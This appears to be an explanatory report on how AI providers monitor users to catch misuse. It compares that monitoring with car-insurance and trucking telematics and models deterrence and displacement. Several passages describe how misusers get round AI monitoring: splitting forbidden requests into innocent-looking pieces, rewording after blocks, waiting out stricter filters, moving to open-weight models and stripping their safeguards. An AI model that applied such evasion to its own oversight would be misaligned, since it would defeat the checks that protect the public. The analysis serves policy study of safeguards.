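# Monitoring AI users to detect misuse: deterrence, displacement and privacy costs

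## How AI providers monitor use, and how insurers monitor drivers

In usage monitoring, software or staff examine what customers do with an AI model after its release. Providers, the companies that run AI models and sell or give access to them, use monitoring to find and stop fraud, hacking, planned violence and other misuse. Whether it achieves this is an open question. People who misuse a monitored model may stop, move their misuse out of the provider's view, or leave the platform and continue elsewhere.

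There is little direct evidence about AI users, but drivers have been measured better. Insurers, employers and regulators have recorded how people drive for more than two decades, and they can compare the recordings with crash counts. Comparing drivers with AI users is useful only where the two kinds of monitoring work alike, so this section first describes how each works.

### From a message to a ban

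Suppose someone spends two weeks complaining to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about a former employer, and then asks when the office building is fullest. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests that would meaningfully help with violence, but none of these messages is plainly such a request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can look harmless alone while the pattern across one long conversation, or several, looks worrying.

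Software screens the messages first. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that score text or activity for signs of misuse) alongside reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. Anthropic builds its classifiers from its own Claude models. Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for one type of harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). The system flags anything that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also produces more false positives, which are innocent uses flagged as misuse.

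When an exchange is flagged at OpenAI, a trained reviewer looks at it, the conversation around it and any relevant behavior over time. In the example, the reviewer would now consider the two weeks of complaints. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case up for closer review or find a violation. For a serious violation, OpenAI closes the account, bans the person's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists milder penalties, including warnings and limits on access, and the company considers severity and past violations when choosing a penalty. Under its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies the user of a confirmed violation and can restrict the person's whole Google account for repeated ones. For someone who keeps years of email there, that is a much more serious threat than losing a chatbot.

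All three companies hear appeals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That ratio is a poor guide to how many bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed.

Providers investigate a few cases in more depth. OpenAI does so when reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, and it reports the user to the police or another authority (a referral) when it judges the risk to others imminent and credible. The user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators try to identify who is behind an operation, ban the accounts involved and, when relevant, share what they learned with governments and other partners.

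### One answer or a whole account

Much of what people call monitoring happens within a single exchange. If a classifier flags a likely request for malware, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it blocks the reply. The user then loses one answer but learns roughly what is blocked, and can reword the request and try again.

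When a provider monitors an account over time, a violation can have greater consequences because the penalty depends on the user's history. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, then lift them after a period with few or no violations. Car insurers similarly surcharge drivers after an accident and later let the surcharge lapse.

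Some misuse is visible only when an account's requests are viewed together. A network of fake political commentators, for example, may request thousands of short posts, none of them objectionable. To catch this, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and the system then analyzes the summaries together. The company also compares sudden spikes in an account's activity with typical use. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists similar cases that a check on one exchange can miss, including people who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research.

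All of these checks require stored data, so a provider that deletes each exchange immediately after answering cannot run them.

### What providers store, and for how long

The table gives the main retention periods in the three companies' 2026 policies. For consumer accounts, the sources are OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers Google's Gemini assistant. For business access, the sources are OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and Google's documentation for cloud customers.

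| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting |
| Consumer chats that draw attention | Longer, where security or legal obligations require it | Flagged chats up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
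| Business access, standard terms | Monitoring logs up to 30 days | Inputs and outputs up to 30 days; flagged ones up to 2 years | Suspicious prompts up to 90 days |

Consumers can shorten these periods but cannot opt out of monitoring. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps chats for 72 hours even when the user has turned off saved activity. It still uses those chats, with help from human reviewers, to protect the company and the public.

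Keeping data for a long time does not always mean watching a person closely. Google detaches chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, so the chats it stores for three years are of limited use for tracing anyone. Anthropic keeps classifier scores for seven years, which can be five years longer than it keeps the flagged text. Once the text is deleted, the score still shows that someone was flagged, but nobody can read the text to check whether the flag was right.

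### When the customer is a business

Many people use a model through another company's product. The company connects its product to the model through an application programming interface (API), so the provider sees requests from one customer that may have a million users of its own. Anthropic lets the company decide whether to pass along an identifier for each user, and asks for it in scrambled form to protect privacy. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the customer's whole account.

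Penalties can therefore affect people who did nothing wrong. For its models with special cybersecurity rules, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a whole organization if suspicious traffic passes a threshold and the organization has not supplied user identifiers. If it has supplied them, OpenAI can cut off only the individual user, after human review and warnings. This resembles truck fleet insurance, in which the insurer deals with the company, which then deals with the driver.

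Some businesses also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs, with some exceptions. Anthropic may still keep flagged material for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*, and OpenAI retains images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI also makes customers with such an agreement responsible for their own users' conduct.

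These agreements conflicted with account-level monitoring in 2026. From June 9, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). Its stated reason, in *Covered Models*, was that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that regulated firms objected, Microsoft restricted its internal use, and Anthropic changed course within three months. Eligible customers temporarily regained zero retention while the company prepared a replacement.

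That replacement still keeps the history, but stores it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a design in which the data can sit in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of the data and sends flags to the customer's own staff. OpenAI's counterpart, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert and gives OpenAI only its category and severity, which OpenAI can use to decide on enforcement. Both designs suit a bank that worries about a stolen password or a rogue employee. They look weaker when the customer itself is the misuser, because the evidence then incriminates the people best placed to read it.

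How closely a provider monitors customers can also depend on their contract. Google logs suspicious prompts from cloud customers on its standard online terms, but by default exempts those with a negotiated master agreement. However, when Google resells certain advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days unless the model's maker has approved an exemption.

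### How telematics works

Telematics means devices or phone apps that record how a vehicle is driven and send the data to an insurer, employer or regulator. The recorder may be a device plugged into the car's diagnostic port, a box built in by the manufacturer, or the driver's phone. It typically logs distance, time of day, speed and sharp changes in motion. A program might count a "hard brake" whenever the car slows by more than about seven miles per hour in one second. Phone apps can also detect when the driver is handling the phone.

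Usage-based insurance is car insurance priced partly on recorded driving. Software scores the driving and uses the score to calculate the price. Drivers often get a small discount for enrolling, which may grow or shrink at renewal. Some insurers also raise the price for a bad score, and a few cancel the policy for extreme speeding. Some programs record for only a few months, while others record indefinitely. Drivers get quick feedback because they can usually see their score and sometimes hear a beep when they brake hard.

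Insurers want this information for two reasons. The first is moral hazard, which means that an insured driver may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. The second is that an insurer who cannot tell careful drivers from careless ones has to charge both about the same.

Employers use the same equipment with different consequences. A camera in a delivery van may save a short clip when the van swerves, and a manager can watch it and coach the driver, withhold a bonus or dismiss them. Regulators mostly want to enforce a specific rule. In the United States, most long-haul truckers must carry an electronic logging device, which records driving time from the engine rather than from the driver's notes. A roadside inspector can read the log and order drivers to stop if they have exceeded the legal hours.

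Insurers and AI providers follow fairly similar steps. A sensor or classifier produces a score, someone may review it, and a consequence follows. However, an insurer scores every driver it monitors and can reward the good ones, whereas AI providers act mainly against the small share of users they flag. The closest thing to a reward from an AI provider is access to a restricted model, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic opens only to approved partners.

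### Deterrence, displacement and selection

Deterrence means people refrain from misconduct altogether because they expect to be caught. For example, a driver slows down because their insurer's app is running, or a would-be fraudster never asks any AI model for a phishing email.

Displacement is misconduct that moves instead of stopping. It can move to another act, as when a driver whose app records speed but not phone use keeps to the limit but goes on texting, or when an AI user splits a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces. It can move to another time, as when a driver behaves only during the recorded months, or an AI user waits for the stricter filters to lapse. It can also move elsewhere, as when a driver borrows a car that has no device, or an AI user switches to another provider or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without its developer seeing how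 it is used.

Selection is a change in who the customers are, not in how they behave. If careful drivers are the ones who volunteer for telematics, the monitored group will crash less even if the device has no effect on anyone's driving. On an AI platform, selection can occur when misusers leave, and also when law-abiding customers leave because they dislike being watched. Those who stay may show a chilling effect, giving up lawful activity because someone may be watching.

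A provider's own logs show the same decline whether people give up on misuse, learn to evade detection or move to a competitor. In a hypothetical example, a provider sees 1,000 accounts attempting fraud in one month, tightens its monitoring, and sees 400 six months later. Of the missing 600, 100 people gave up, 200 learned to phrase requests so that the classifier misses them, and 300 went to a competitor. The logs show a 60 percent fall, but the number of people attempting fraud with AI has fallen by only 10 percent.

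Bans complicate the count further because they shut people out whether or not the threat of a ban deters anyone. Criminologists call this effect incapacitation. It lasts until the banned person opens a new account or finds another model.

### How drivers differ from AI users

Most drivers do not want to crash, so they can benefit from a device that shows when they brake too hard. Part of any improvement may come from this information rather than from fear of a penalty. Some AI misusers intend harm, and they can use similar feedback to learn what the provider fails to catch. But many people who break a provider's rules are curious, careless or unaware of the rule, and evidence from drivers probably applies better to them than to professional criminals.

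AI users can also leave much more easily than drivers. Every country in the European Union and nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance. A driver who dislikes telematics can often choose an ordinary policy, but cannot lawfully go without insurance. An AI user can open an account with another provider in minutes. AI accounts also identify people less reliably than car registration plates and driver's licenses do, because one person may hold many accounts and a business account may have many users.

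The most important difference for evidence is that most records of crashes exist whether or not a driver is monitored, while most AI misuse is recorded only if the monitoring catches it. Crashes leave wrecked cars, insurance claims and police reports, so researchers can compare monitored drivers with unmonitored ones. With AI, a fall in detected misuse could mean less misuse or worse detection, and a rise could mean more misuse or better detection. Totals of banned accounts do not resolve this ambiguity. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes accounts closed for breaching its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, and nobody knows how many misusers the company missed.

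## Economic models of deterrence, displacement and customer selection

A provider cannot tell from its records whether misusers who disappear have given up or gone elsewhere, but economic models can show when each choice would benefit them more. Most such models build on Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which analyzed crime as an ordinary decision. A person offends when they expect to gain more from the offense than from spending the same time and money on something else. Becker thought criminals could have the same motives as other people and differ only in the benefits and costs they face.

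In the simplest economic model of deterrence, the expected penalty for an offense is the chance of getting caught times the size of the penalty. Suppose a driver values ten saved minutes at $5 and faces a 1 percent chance of a $200 fine for speeding. The expected fine is $2, so the driver speeds. If better enforcement raises the chance to 5 percent, the expected fine is $10 and the driver slows down. Raising the fine to $1,000 at the original 1 percent would work equally well on a driver who cares only about the expected fine. Real offenders may respond differently to the chance of a penalty than to its size. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment.

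In theory, enforcers can save money by making penalties rare but severe, because a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one, while catching more people takes more police. AI providers can make little use of this because, on their own authority, they can do little more than close accounts. A person who can open a new account in an hour loses about an hour. A provider whose penalty is this small has to catch misuse often or make new accounts harder to get.

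In Becker's comparison, the offender's alternative to the crime matters as much as the penalty. A higher expected penalty prevents a fraud if the fraudster's next-best option is honest work, but only moves it to another AI model if the next-best option is to commit the same fraud there. Predicting which will happen requires knowing what the fraudster's alternatives are and how much worse they are.

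### A propagandist with three options

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, put numbers on such a choice. A propagandist wants a large number of short social media posts and can get them in three ways: pay people to write them, use a provider's monitored model, or run an open-weight model privately. With either model, staff review each output before posting it. The symbols are:

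- w, the hourly wage, and L, the number of posts a person writes in an hour, so that a handwritten post costs w/L
- α, how many times faster a person can review an output than write a post
- IC, the cost of running the model for one output
- p, the share of outputs good enough to post (p₁ for the monitored model, p₂ for the open-weight one)
- λ, the chance that the provider detects the misuse on any one output
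- P, what each detection costs the propagandist
- FC, the fixed cost of setting up the open-weight model

Reviewing one output costs w/(αL) and generating it costs IC, for a total of c. If only a fraction p of outputs are usable, the propagandist needs an average of 1/p outputs for each post, so each post costs c/p. If half are usable, for example, each post takes two outputs and costs 2c.

| Method | Cost per usable post |
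|---|---|
| Writing by hand | w/L |
| Monitored model | (c + Pλ) / p₁ |
| Open-weight model | c / p₂, plus a share of FC |

Leaving the fixed cost aside, the monitored model is cheaper than the open-weight one as long as

**Pλ < c × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂**

The left side of the inequality is Becker's product, the penalty times the probability of incurring it. The right side is the cost of reviewing an output times the monitored model's proportional advantage in quality. The propagandist keeps using the monitored model as long as the expected cost of bans is less than the cost of the extra reviewing that a worse model would require.

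Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda operations. Musser also assumed, based on studies of programmers, that reviewing is two to ten times faster than writing, and supposed that getting around a ban takes half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, which costs $6.84 on average. Because all of these inputs are uncertain, Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of them.

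Suppose c is $0.08, near the middle of Musser's ranges, and P is $6.84. If the open-weight model is 90 percent as good, the monitored model's advantage is 11 percent, which is worth about 0.9 cents per output. Dividing by $6.84 gives a switching point of about 0.13 percent, so the propagandist leaves once bans come more often than about once every 770 outputs. If the open-weight model is only half as good, the advantage is worth the full 8 cents, and the propagandist stays until detection reaches about 1.2 percent.

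The next table extends the example to a campaign of ten million posts. It assumes that 80 percent of the monitored model's outputs are usable and that a handwritten post costs $0.44, Musser's average.

| Best alternative to the monitored model | Detection per output at which the user leaves | Average outputs between bans at that point | Most that monitoring can cost the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
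| Open-weight model, 90% as good | 0.13% | 770 | $0.1 million |
| Open-weight model, half as good | 1.2% | 85 | $1.0 million |
| Writing by hand | 4.0% | 25 | $3.4 million |

The last column has a ceiling because a user who has left pays nothing more, however good the detection becomes.

### What Musser found

When the only alternative was writing by hand, a 10 percent chance of detection per output removed the incentive to use the model in nearly all simulations. At rates below about 0.1 percent, monitoring cost the propagandist very little. If 75 percent of the model's outputs were usable, full deterrence required an average detection rate of 4 percent, with a 95 percent range from 0.9 to 12 percent. *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists*, Musser's plain-language summary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that a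 10 percent rate would be extremely hard to achieve in practice.

Monitoring raises costs much less when an open-weight alternative is available. If the alternative is 90 percent as good as the monitored model, and both produce usable posts more than half the time, even ideal monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts, or less than 2.5 cents per post. Without the alternative, it could add up to about $3.5 million.

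One estimate in Musser's sensitivity analysis is hard to reconcile with this. For a monitored model with 75 percent usable outputs and an open-weight one with 70 percent, the analysis puts the maximum cost at $740,000, with a 95 percent range from $44,000 to $3.0 million. But putting Musser's average inputs into the condition above yields only about $100,000 for that pair, and even the most favorable inputs yield less than $1 million. The lower figures seem more trustworthy. With either set of figures, the open-weight model removes most of the cost monitoring could otherwise impose.

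Musser fixed the number of posts in advance, so the calculation can't show whether monitoring reduces the amount of propaganda. In it, monitoring can only make the posts more expensive or change how the propagandist produces them. A real operation with a fixed budget might post less when its costs rise, so monitoring could deter some propaganda, but at 2.5 cents a post the effect would probably be small.

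### Inputs that have aged

Musser priced GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, at $60 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged 4 yuan per million tokens of off-peak output from its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). That is roughly a hundredth of the GPT-4 price. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3 to 1,000 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level.

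Cheaper computing barely changes the switching points because wages made up most of the cost, but cheaper reviewing would lower them a lot. Musser assumed that a person approves every post, and software could now do much of that work. If the review cost c fell from 8 cents to 0.8 cents, a better model would save the propagandist less, and the switching point for the 90 percent model would drop from 0.13 percent to 0.013 percent.

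The penalty may also be too high, which would have the opposite effect. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports what vendors charge to get a fake account past text-message verification. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. These prices cover online platforms in general and exclude the buyer's own time. Buyers also do not always get a working account. When tested on American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked only 21 percent of the time. Still, if a ban cost just $0.26, a provider would have to catch 3.4 percent of outputs before a user with a 90 percent alternative would leave.

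So the exact percentages are of little use today. The relationship between them is more durable, and it depends heavily on the gap between p₁ and p₂, which may now be close to zero for short posts. If the gap is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is also zero, and any detection makes the open-weight model cheaper, apart from the cost of setting it up. How far open-weight models lag on harder tasks has to be measured task by task.

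Harder tasks also tend to need more expensive checking. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) points out that when models are used to find exploitable flaws in software, a cheaper model can raise total costs if more of the flaws it reports are false. If a criminal has a specialist paid $100 an hour spend half an hour checking each reported flaw, c is at least $50, and a model that is 90 percent as good wastes about $5.56 of checking per output. With the penalty still at $6.84, the provider would have to catch 81 percent of outputs before switching would save the criminal money. Below that rate, the criminal stays on the monitored model and accepts the bans.

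Monitoring is therefore likely to displace people whose tasks are easy enough for almost any model. People who need the best model will tolerate a good deal of monitoring, but for the same reason, a ban they could not get around would hurt them more.

### The cost of moving

In one of Musser's scenarios, a propagandist can spend $600 on fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) to make a privately run open-weight model as good as a monitored one whose provider detects 0.1 percent of misuse. The expense pays off only after about 130,000 outputs, with a 95 percent range from 38,000 to 420,000, so small operations would keep using the monitored model even if they knew the provider was watching.

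The largest open-weight models need considerably more computing power and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk from these models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but adds that one person who removes a model's safeguards can pass the altered copy to many others. The fixed cost then falls for everyone who obtains that copy.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users are likely to lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, and highly motivated users are the greater concern. Musser doubted that propagandists always minimize costs, and pointed out that manipulated video remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. Some operators had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages to Twitter, apparently without reading them. People that careless might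 stop using AI after a refusal or a quick ban even though a cheaper option was available, a deterrent effect that the cost calculation does not include.

### Prosecution, identity checks and lost intelligence

Musser's penalty covers only the labor of getting back onto the platform, and the risk of prosecution could make it much larger. Suppose that one detection in a thousand led to a prosecution that the user would pay $50,000 to avoid. That would add $50 to the expected penalty and lower the switching point for the 90 percent model from 0.13 percent to about 0.016 percent.

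Whether a harsher penalty prevents any crime depends on how the police find offenders. If they learn of offenders only through the monitored provider, it mainly makes people leave that provider sooner. If they can also trace offenders through victims or payments, switching to an open-weight model does not remove the risk of prosecution, so a harsher penalty makes the crime itself less attractive. In either case, the threat of prosecution is unlikely to deter a propagandist who works for a foreign government and never leaves that country.

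Identity checks make it harder to return after a ban. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this difficulty in time instead of money. Hired testers are timed as they try to get harmful requests past a model's safeguards. Another team works out how long a banned person would need to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the testers' time for every ban. The developer then compares the total with estimates of how long novices attempting large-scale harm would persist.

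In a hypothetical case, a project takes 30 days with an unrestricted model, and refusals and bans add another 60. A novice willing to spend 40 days would finish with the unrestricted model but not with the safeguarded one, while a novice willing to spend 100 days would finish with either. The same monitoring may therefore stop some people and only delay others, which Musser's model of a single calculating propagandist cannot show. But Clymer and colleagues compared the safeguarded model with a world in which the developer had not released it, so their novices have no rival model to turn to. Their formula also leaves out fear of arrest because it counts only time, although they listed reports to the police among the safeguards.

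Musser also assumed a constant chance of detection that resets with each new account. If a provider links accounts and reviews past activity, a large campaign faces a higher λ than a small one, and a ban on one account can lead to bans on others.

Finally, a provider learns about misuse by monitoring it, and loses this source of information when monitoring drives a misuser away. Musser's calculation does not include that loss. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a group that used ChatGPT to translate messages between Chinese and languages including Spanish, Swahili and Haitian Creole. Some of the messages looked like job advertisements offering high pay for minimal work. The group texted one to what seemed to be a random set of British phone numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the investigator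 would have had a suspicious text message but no view of the operation behind it.

### Who stays and who leaves

Monitoring can also drive away ordinary customers who dislike being watched. Suppose a platform has 1,000 ordinary customers and 10 misusers, each of whom does the same amount of harm. When the provider introduces monitoring, 50 ordinary customers and 8 misusers leave, and 6 of those 8 continue their misuse elsewhere.

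Misuse on the platform falls by 80 percent, from 10 people to 2. Total misuse falls by only 20 percent, from 10 people to 8, because the 6 who moved continue their misuse elsewhere. The provider sees only the 80 percent fall. It has also lost 25 ordinary customers for each misuser who stopped.

The people who remain have not changed their behavior, so the improvement on the platform comes entirely from selection. Selection also complicates research on drivers who volunteer for telematics, but researchers can estimate the size of the selection effect from insurance records.

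The result depends on the assumption of equal harm. If the 2 people who gave up were dabblers and the 6 who moved were professionals, total harm would hardly fall. But it could fall by more than the equal-harm assumption implies if the professionals could not do as much damage with another model.

Suppose a rival provider starts with the same mix of customers, does not monitor them, and takes in everyone who moves. It ends up with 1,050 ordinary customers and 16 misusers. Misusers rise from 1.0 to 1.5 percent of its customers, while at the provider that monitors they fall to 0.2 percent.

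An insurer in the rival's position would soon notice that it was getting worse drivers, because it would have more claims to pay. But Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Effects of Monitoring Technology on the Insurance Market*, modeled two car insurers, one of which adopts telematics, and found that the other may have no reason to adopt it even if the equipment is free. Each insurer targets a different kind of driver, so they compete less on price and both can profit at the drivers' expense.

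An AI provider that doesn't monitor its users has even less reason to start. The victims of a fraud usually bear its cost, not the company whose model wrote the emails. The provider also gains subscription revenue from both the 6 additional misusers and the 50 additional ordinary customers. Claims give an insurer a financial reason to monitor, but an AI provider has no equivalent unless the law or bad publicity makes misuse expensive for it.

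### When refusing becomes a bad sign

Customers may also come under pressure to accept monitoring that began as voluntary. Economists call this unravelling. The legal scholar Scott Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explained it with a standard example about a crate of oranges. A buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but cannot open it before paying. The seller may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, to get the full price. Silence now means 99 or fewer, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. This continues until buyers can infer that a silent seller has only one orange.

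Car insurance can unravel in the same way. Suppose five drivers have expected claims of $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each the average, $600. It then offers a monitored policy priced at each driver's own expected claims.

The $200 and $400 drivers accept monitoring at once. The other three average $800, so the insurer raises the unmonitored price to that level, and the $600 driver accepts too. The unmonitored price then rises to $900, which is more than the $800 driver would pay under monitoring, so that driver also accepts. Only the $1,000 driver is left, and the insurer can infer that figure from the refusal alone.

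These drivers accepted voluntarily and for sensible reasons, but each acceptance made it harder for the rest to keep their data private. Peppet therefore argued that giving people control over their data does not necessarily protect them. The right to refuse gives drivers little protection if the insurer treats a refusal as evidence of bad driving.

Unravelling can also stop partway. Suppose each of the five drivers would pay $150 a year to avoid tracking. The first three still accept it, because each saves at least $200. The $800 driver would save only $100 and refuses, so two drivers remain unmonitored and pay $900 each. Peppet also discussed other obstacles. The other side may not draw an unfavorable conclusion from silence. Patients, for example, apparently assume that their hospital is good even though it publishes no ratings. Social norms can also discourage disclosure. When American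 colleges made admission test scores optional, Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold even reasonably good scores, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. Peppet expected such obstacles to slow unravelling in most markets but not stop it.

The obstacles to unravelling look larger among AI customers. Consumers on the main platforms cannot opt out of monitoring, so refusing it can be a signal only where customers have a choice, as with business contracts and access to restricted models. A hospital or law firm that asks a provider not to store its data has an obvious innocent reason, so the provider would learn little from the request. Unravelling also requires information that the other side can verify, but an AI user can keep one account clean for the provider to inspect and commit fraud from another.

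## Drivers monitored by trial or by law

Insured drivers who volunteer for tracking appear to become about 30 percent safer while tracked, but volunteers may be unusually willing to change. Drivers who had no choice are a better test of monitoring's effect. Experimenters in Georgia and Kenya chose which minibus drivers would be monitored, and the United States government required nearly all long-haul truckers to carry a recorder.

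### An observer on the minibus

CRRC Georgia's *Safer Transit Options for Passengers* describes a trial that the research organization ran in late 2016. Observers rode on more than 300 minibus trips in three waves and counted cigarettes, phone calls, illegal passes and other lapses. In the first wave, drivers did not know a passenger was taking notes. In the second, observers told drivers on similar routes that they were monitoring the trip, that someone would return unannounced in the coming weeks, and that the safest drivers would get a petrol voucher. In the third, about two weeks later, observers rode with these drivers again without telling them. They also rode with drivers who had never been part of the scheme, to see whether word had spread.

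| Incidents per trip | Change when drivers knew an observer was aboard | Change about two weeks later, when they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | −8.3 | +4.0 |
| Illegal passes | −2.7 | +1.6 |
| Aggressive maneuvers | −2.4 | +1.1 |
| Cigarettes | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| Phone calls | −1.2 | +0.8 |

Smoking a cigarette counts the same as an illegal pass in the total, but illegal passes and aggressive maneuvers account for about three-fifths of the initial fall, so most of the fall was in dangerous driving. Average speed fell by only 3.3 kilometers per hour, which could easily be due to chance.

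Drivers were certain that someone was watching in the second wave but knew only that someone might be in the third, by which time about half of the improvement had gone. The half that remained is the better guide to deterrence, because a driver who waits for the observer to get off before lighting a cigarette has only postponed smoking.

CRRC Georgia concluded that the reductions in drivers' smoking and illegal passing lasted, because neither rebound was statistically significant. This seems right for smoking. For illegal passing, the estimated rebound was more than half the size of the original reduction, and the trial was too small to distinguish that from no rebound.

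On nine of ten measures, drivers who had not heard about the scheme drove no better in the third wave than uninformed drivers had in the first. CRRC Georgia attributed the difference on the tenth, speed, to chance. Two weeks is a short time for news to spread, but the result suggests that monitoring deters only people who know about it. An AI provider that mentions monitoring only in its terms of service may not deter many users.

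The trial is also limited because CRRC Georgia could offer only a reward. It expected fines to work better, since people usually respond more to losses than to gains, but it did not test any. AI providers have mostly penalties and few rewards available, so the size of the Georgian effect is a poor guide to the effect of a threatened ban.

The analysis also relied on matching. CRRC Georgia paired informed trips with similar uninformed ones, using an algorithm to weight each characteristic, rather than simply comparing group averages as researchers can in a simple randomized trial. Matching corrects only for recorded differences. The informed and uninformed trips also took place in different waves, so a change in traffic or weather could have contributed to the fall. The probability of getting the overall fall by chance alone was about one in ten million, but that calculation accounts for neither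 problem.

### Owners who could see the data

In Nairobi, the owner of a minibus typically hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target, which averaged about $31 before the Kenyan trial began. The driver keeps any fares above the target, and the owner pays for repairs. This creates much the same moral hazard that insurers face, because a driver stuck in traffic can earn more by taking a bumpy, unlicensed shortcut while the owner pays for the damaged shock absorbers.

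In *Monitoring in Small Firms*, Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer (2024) tested whether better information would help minibus owners. They fitted trackers to 255 minibuses, each belonging to someone who owned only one. For six months, 126 randomly selected owners could use a phone app to see where their minibus was, how long it had been running, and how often it had sped or braked sharply. The other 129 owners had to wait for the app.

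Every driver learned that the minibus had a tracker, and the researchers did not tell drivers in either group whether the owner could see the data. Any difference between the groups therefore comes from what the owners did with the data rather than from drivers knowing about the tracker. If the tracker's presence alone made all the drivers more careful and cut repair costs by 20 percent, costs would fall equally in both groups and the comparison would show no effect.

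Owners with access to the app cut their drivers' daily target by about 5 percent, and their repair costs fell by roughly 45 percent, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Transit systems in Kenya demonstrate some potential upsides of worker monitoring technologies*. Their profits were up by almost 14 percent in the fourth month. The lower target gave drivers less reason to take risks, and the app let owners see whether they did.

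The evidence for the savings is stronger than the evidence for how they came about. *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported that the fall in the target was not statistically significant. The repair savings grew steadily, and the headline figure of 46 percent, or about $2 a day, is for the sixth month rather than an average over the trial. The researchers had planned to pool all six months but decided that pooling hid the trend. This was reasonable, but monthly figures are noisier. The savings figures also rely on owners' own reports of their repair costs.

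Monitoring mainly reduced the risks that owners paid for. Drivers stayed about 400 meters closer to their licensed routes. They also worked about an hour and a half longer per day, in a job where 14-hour days were already normal, and earned about the same revenue as before. In a companion paper, the same team found no significant decline in safety despite the longer hours.

Kelley and colleagues estimated in 2021 that monitoring made the job worth about 7 percent less to drivers because they worked harder for similar pay. Yet 98 percent of the drivers said at the end of the study that they preferred having the device. UC Santa Cruz attributes this to better relations with the owners, who had often doubted their drivers' honesty. The estimate did not include the value of being trusted, which may explain why the two results conflict.

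An AI provider that stores logs and never acts on them is in the same position as the Kenyan owners without the app. Owners with the app knew exactly who was driving, decided each day whether to rehire him, and could change what he earned from bad behavior. Most AI providers lack these advantages, but a company that receives alerts about its own employees' use of an AI model has similar ones.

### Truckers and the 11-hour limit

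American truckers may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour window, according to the trade news site FreightWaves. They used to record their hours in paper logs, which were fairly easy to falsify. On December 18, 2017, the government began requiring nearly all of them to use electronic logging devices, and strict enforcement started the following April. The Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

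In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied the mandate's effects using four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to the start of September 2018. Many of the largest trucking companies, or carriers, had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. The researchers used eight of these as a control group and measured how much more the small carriers changed than the large ones.

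Single-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer working-hours violations after the mandate, according to the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works. But they had 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Their crashes did not decrease and may have increased. Scott and colleagues use a criminology term, offense displacement, for this shift from a monitored offense to an unmonitored one.

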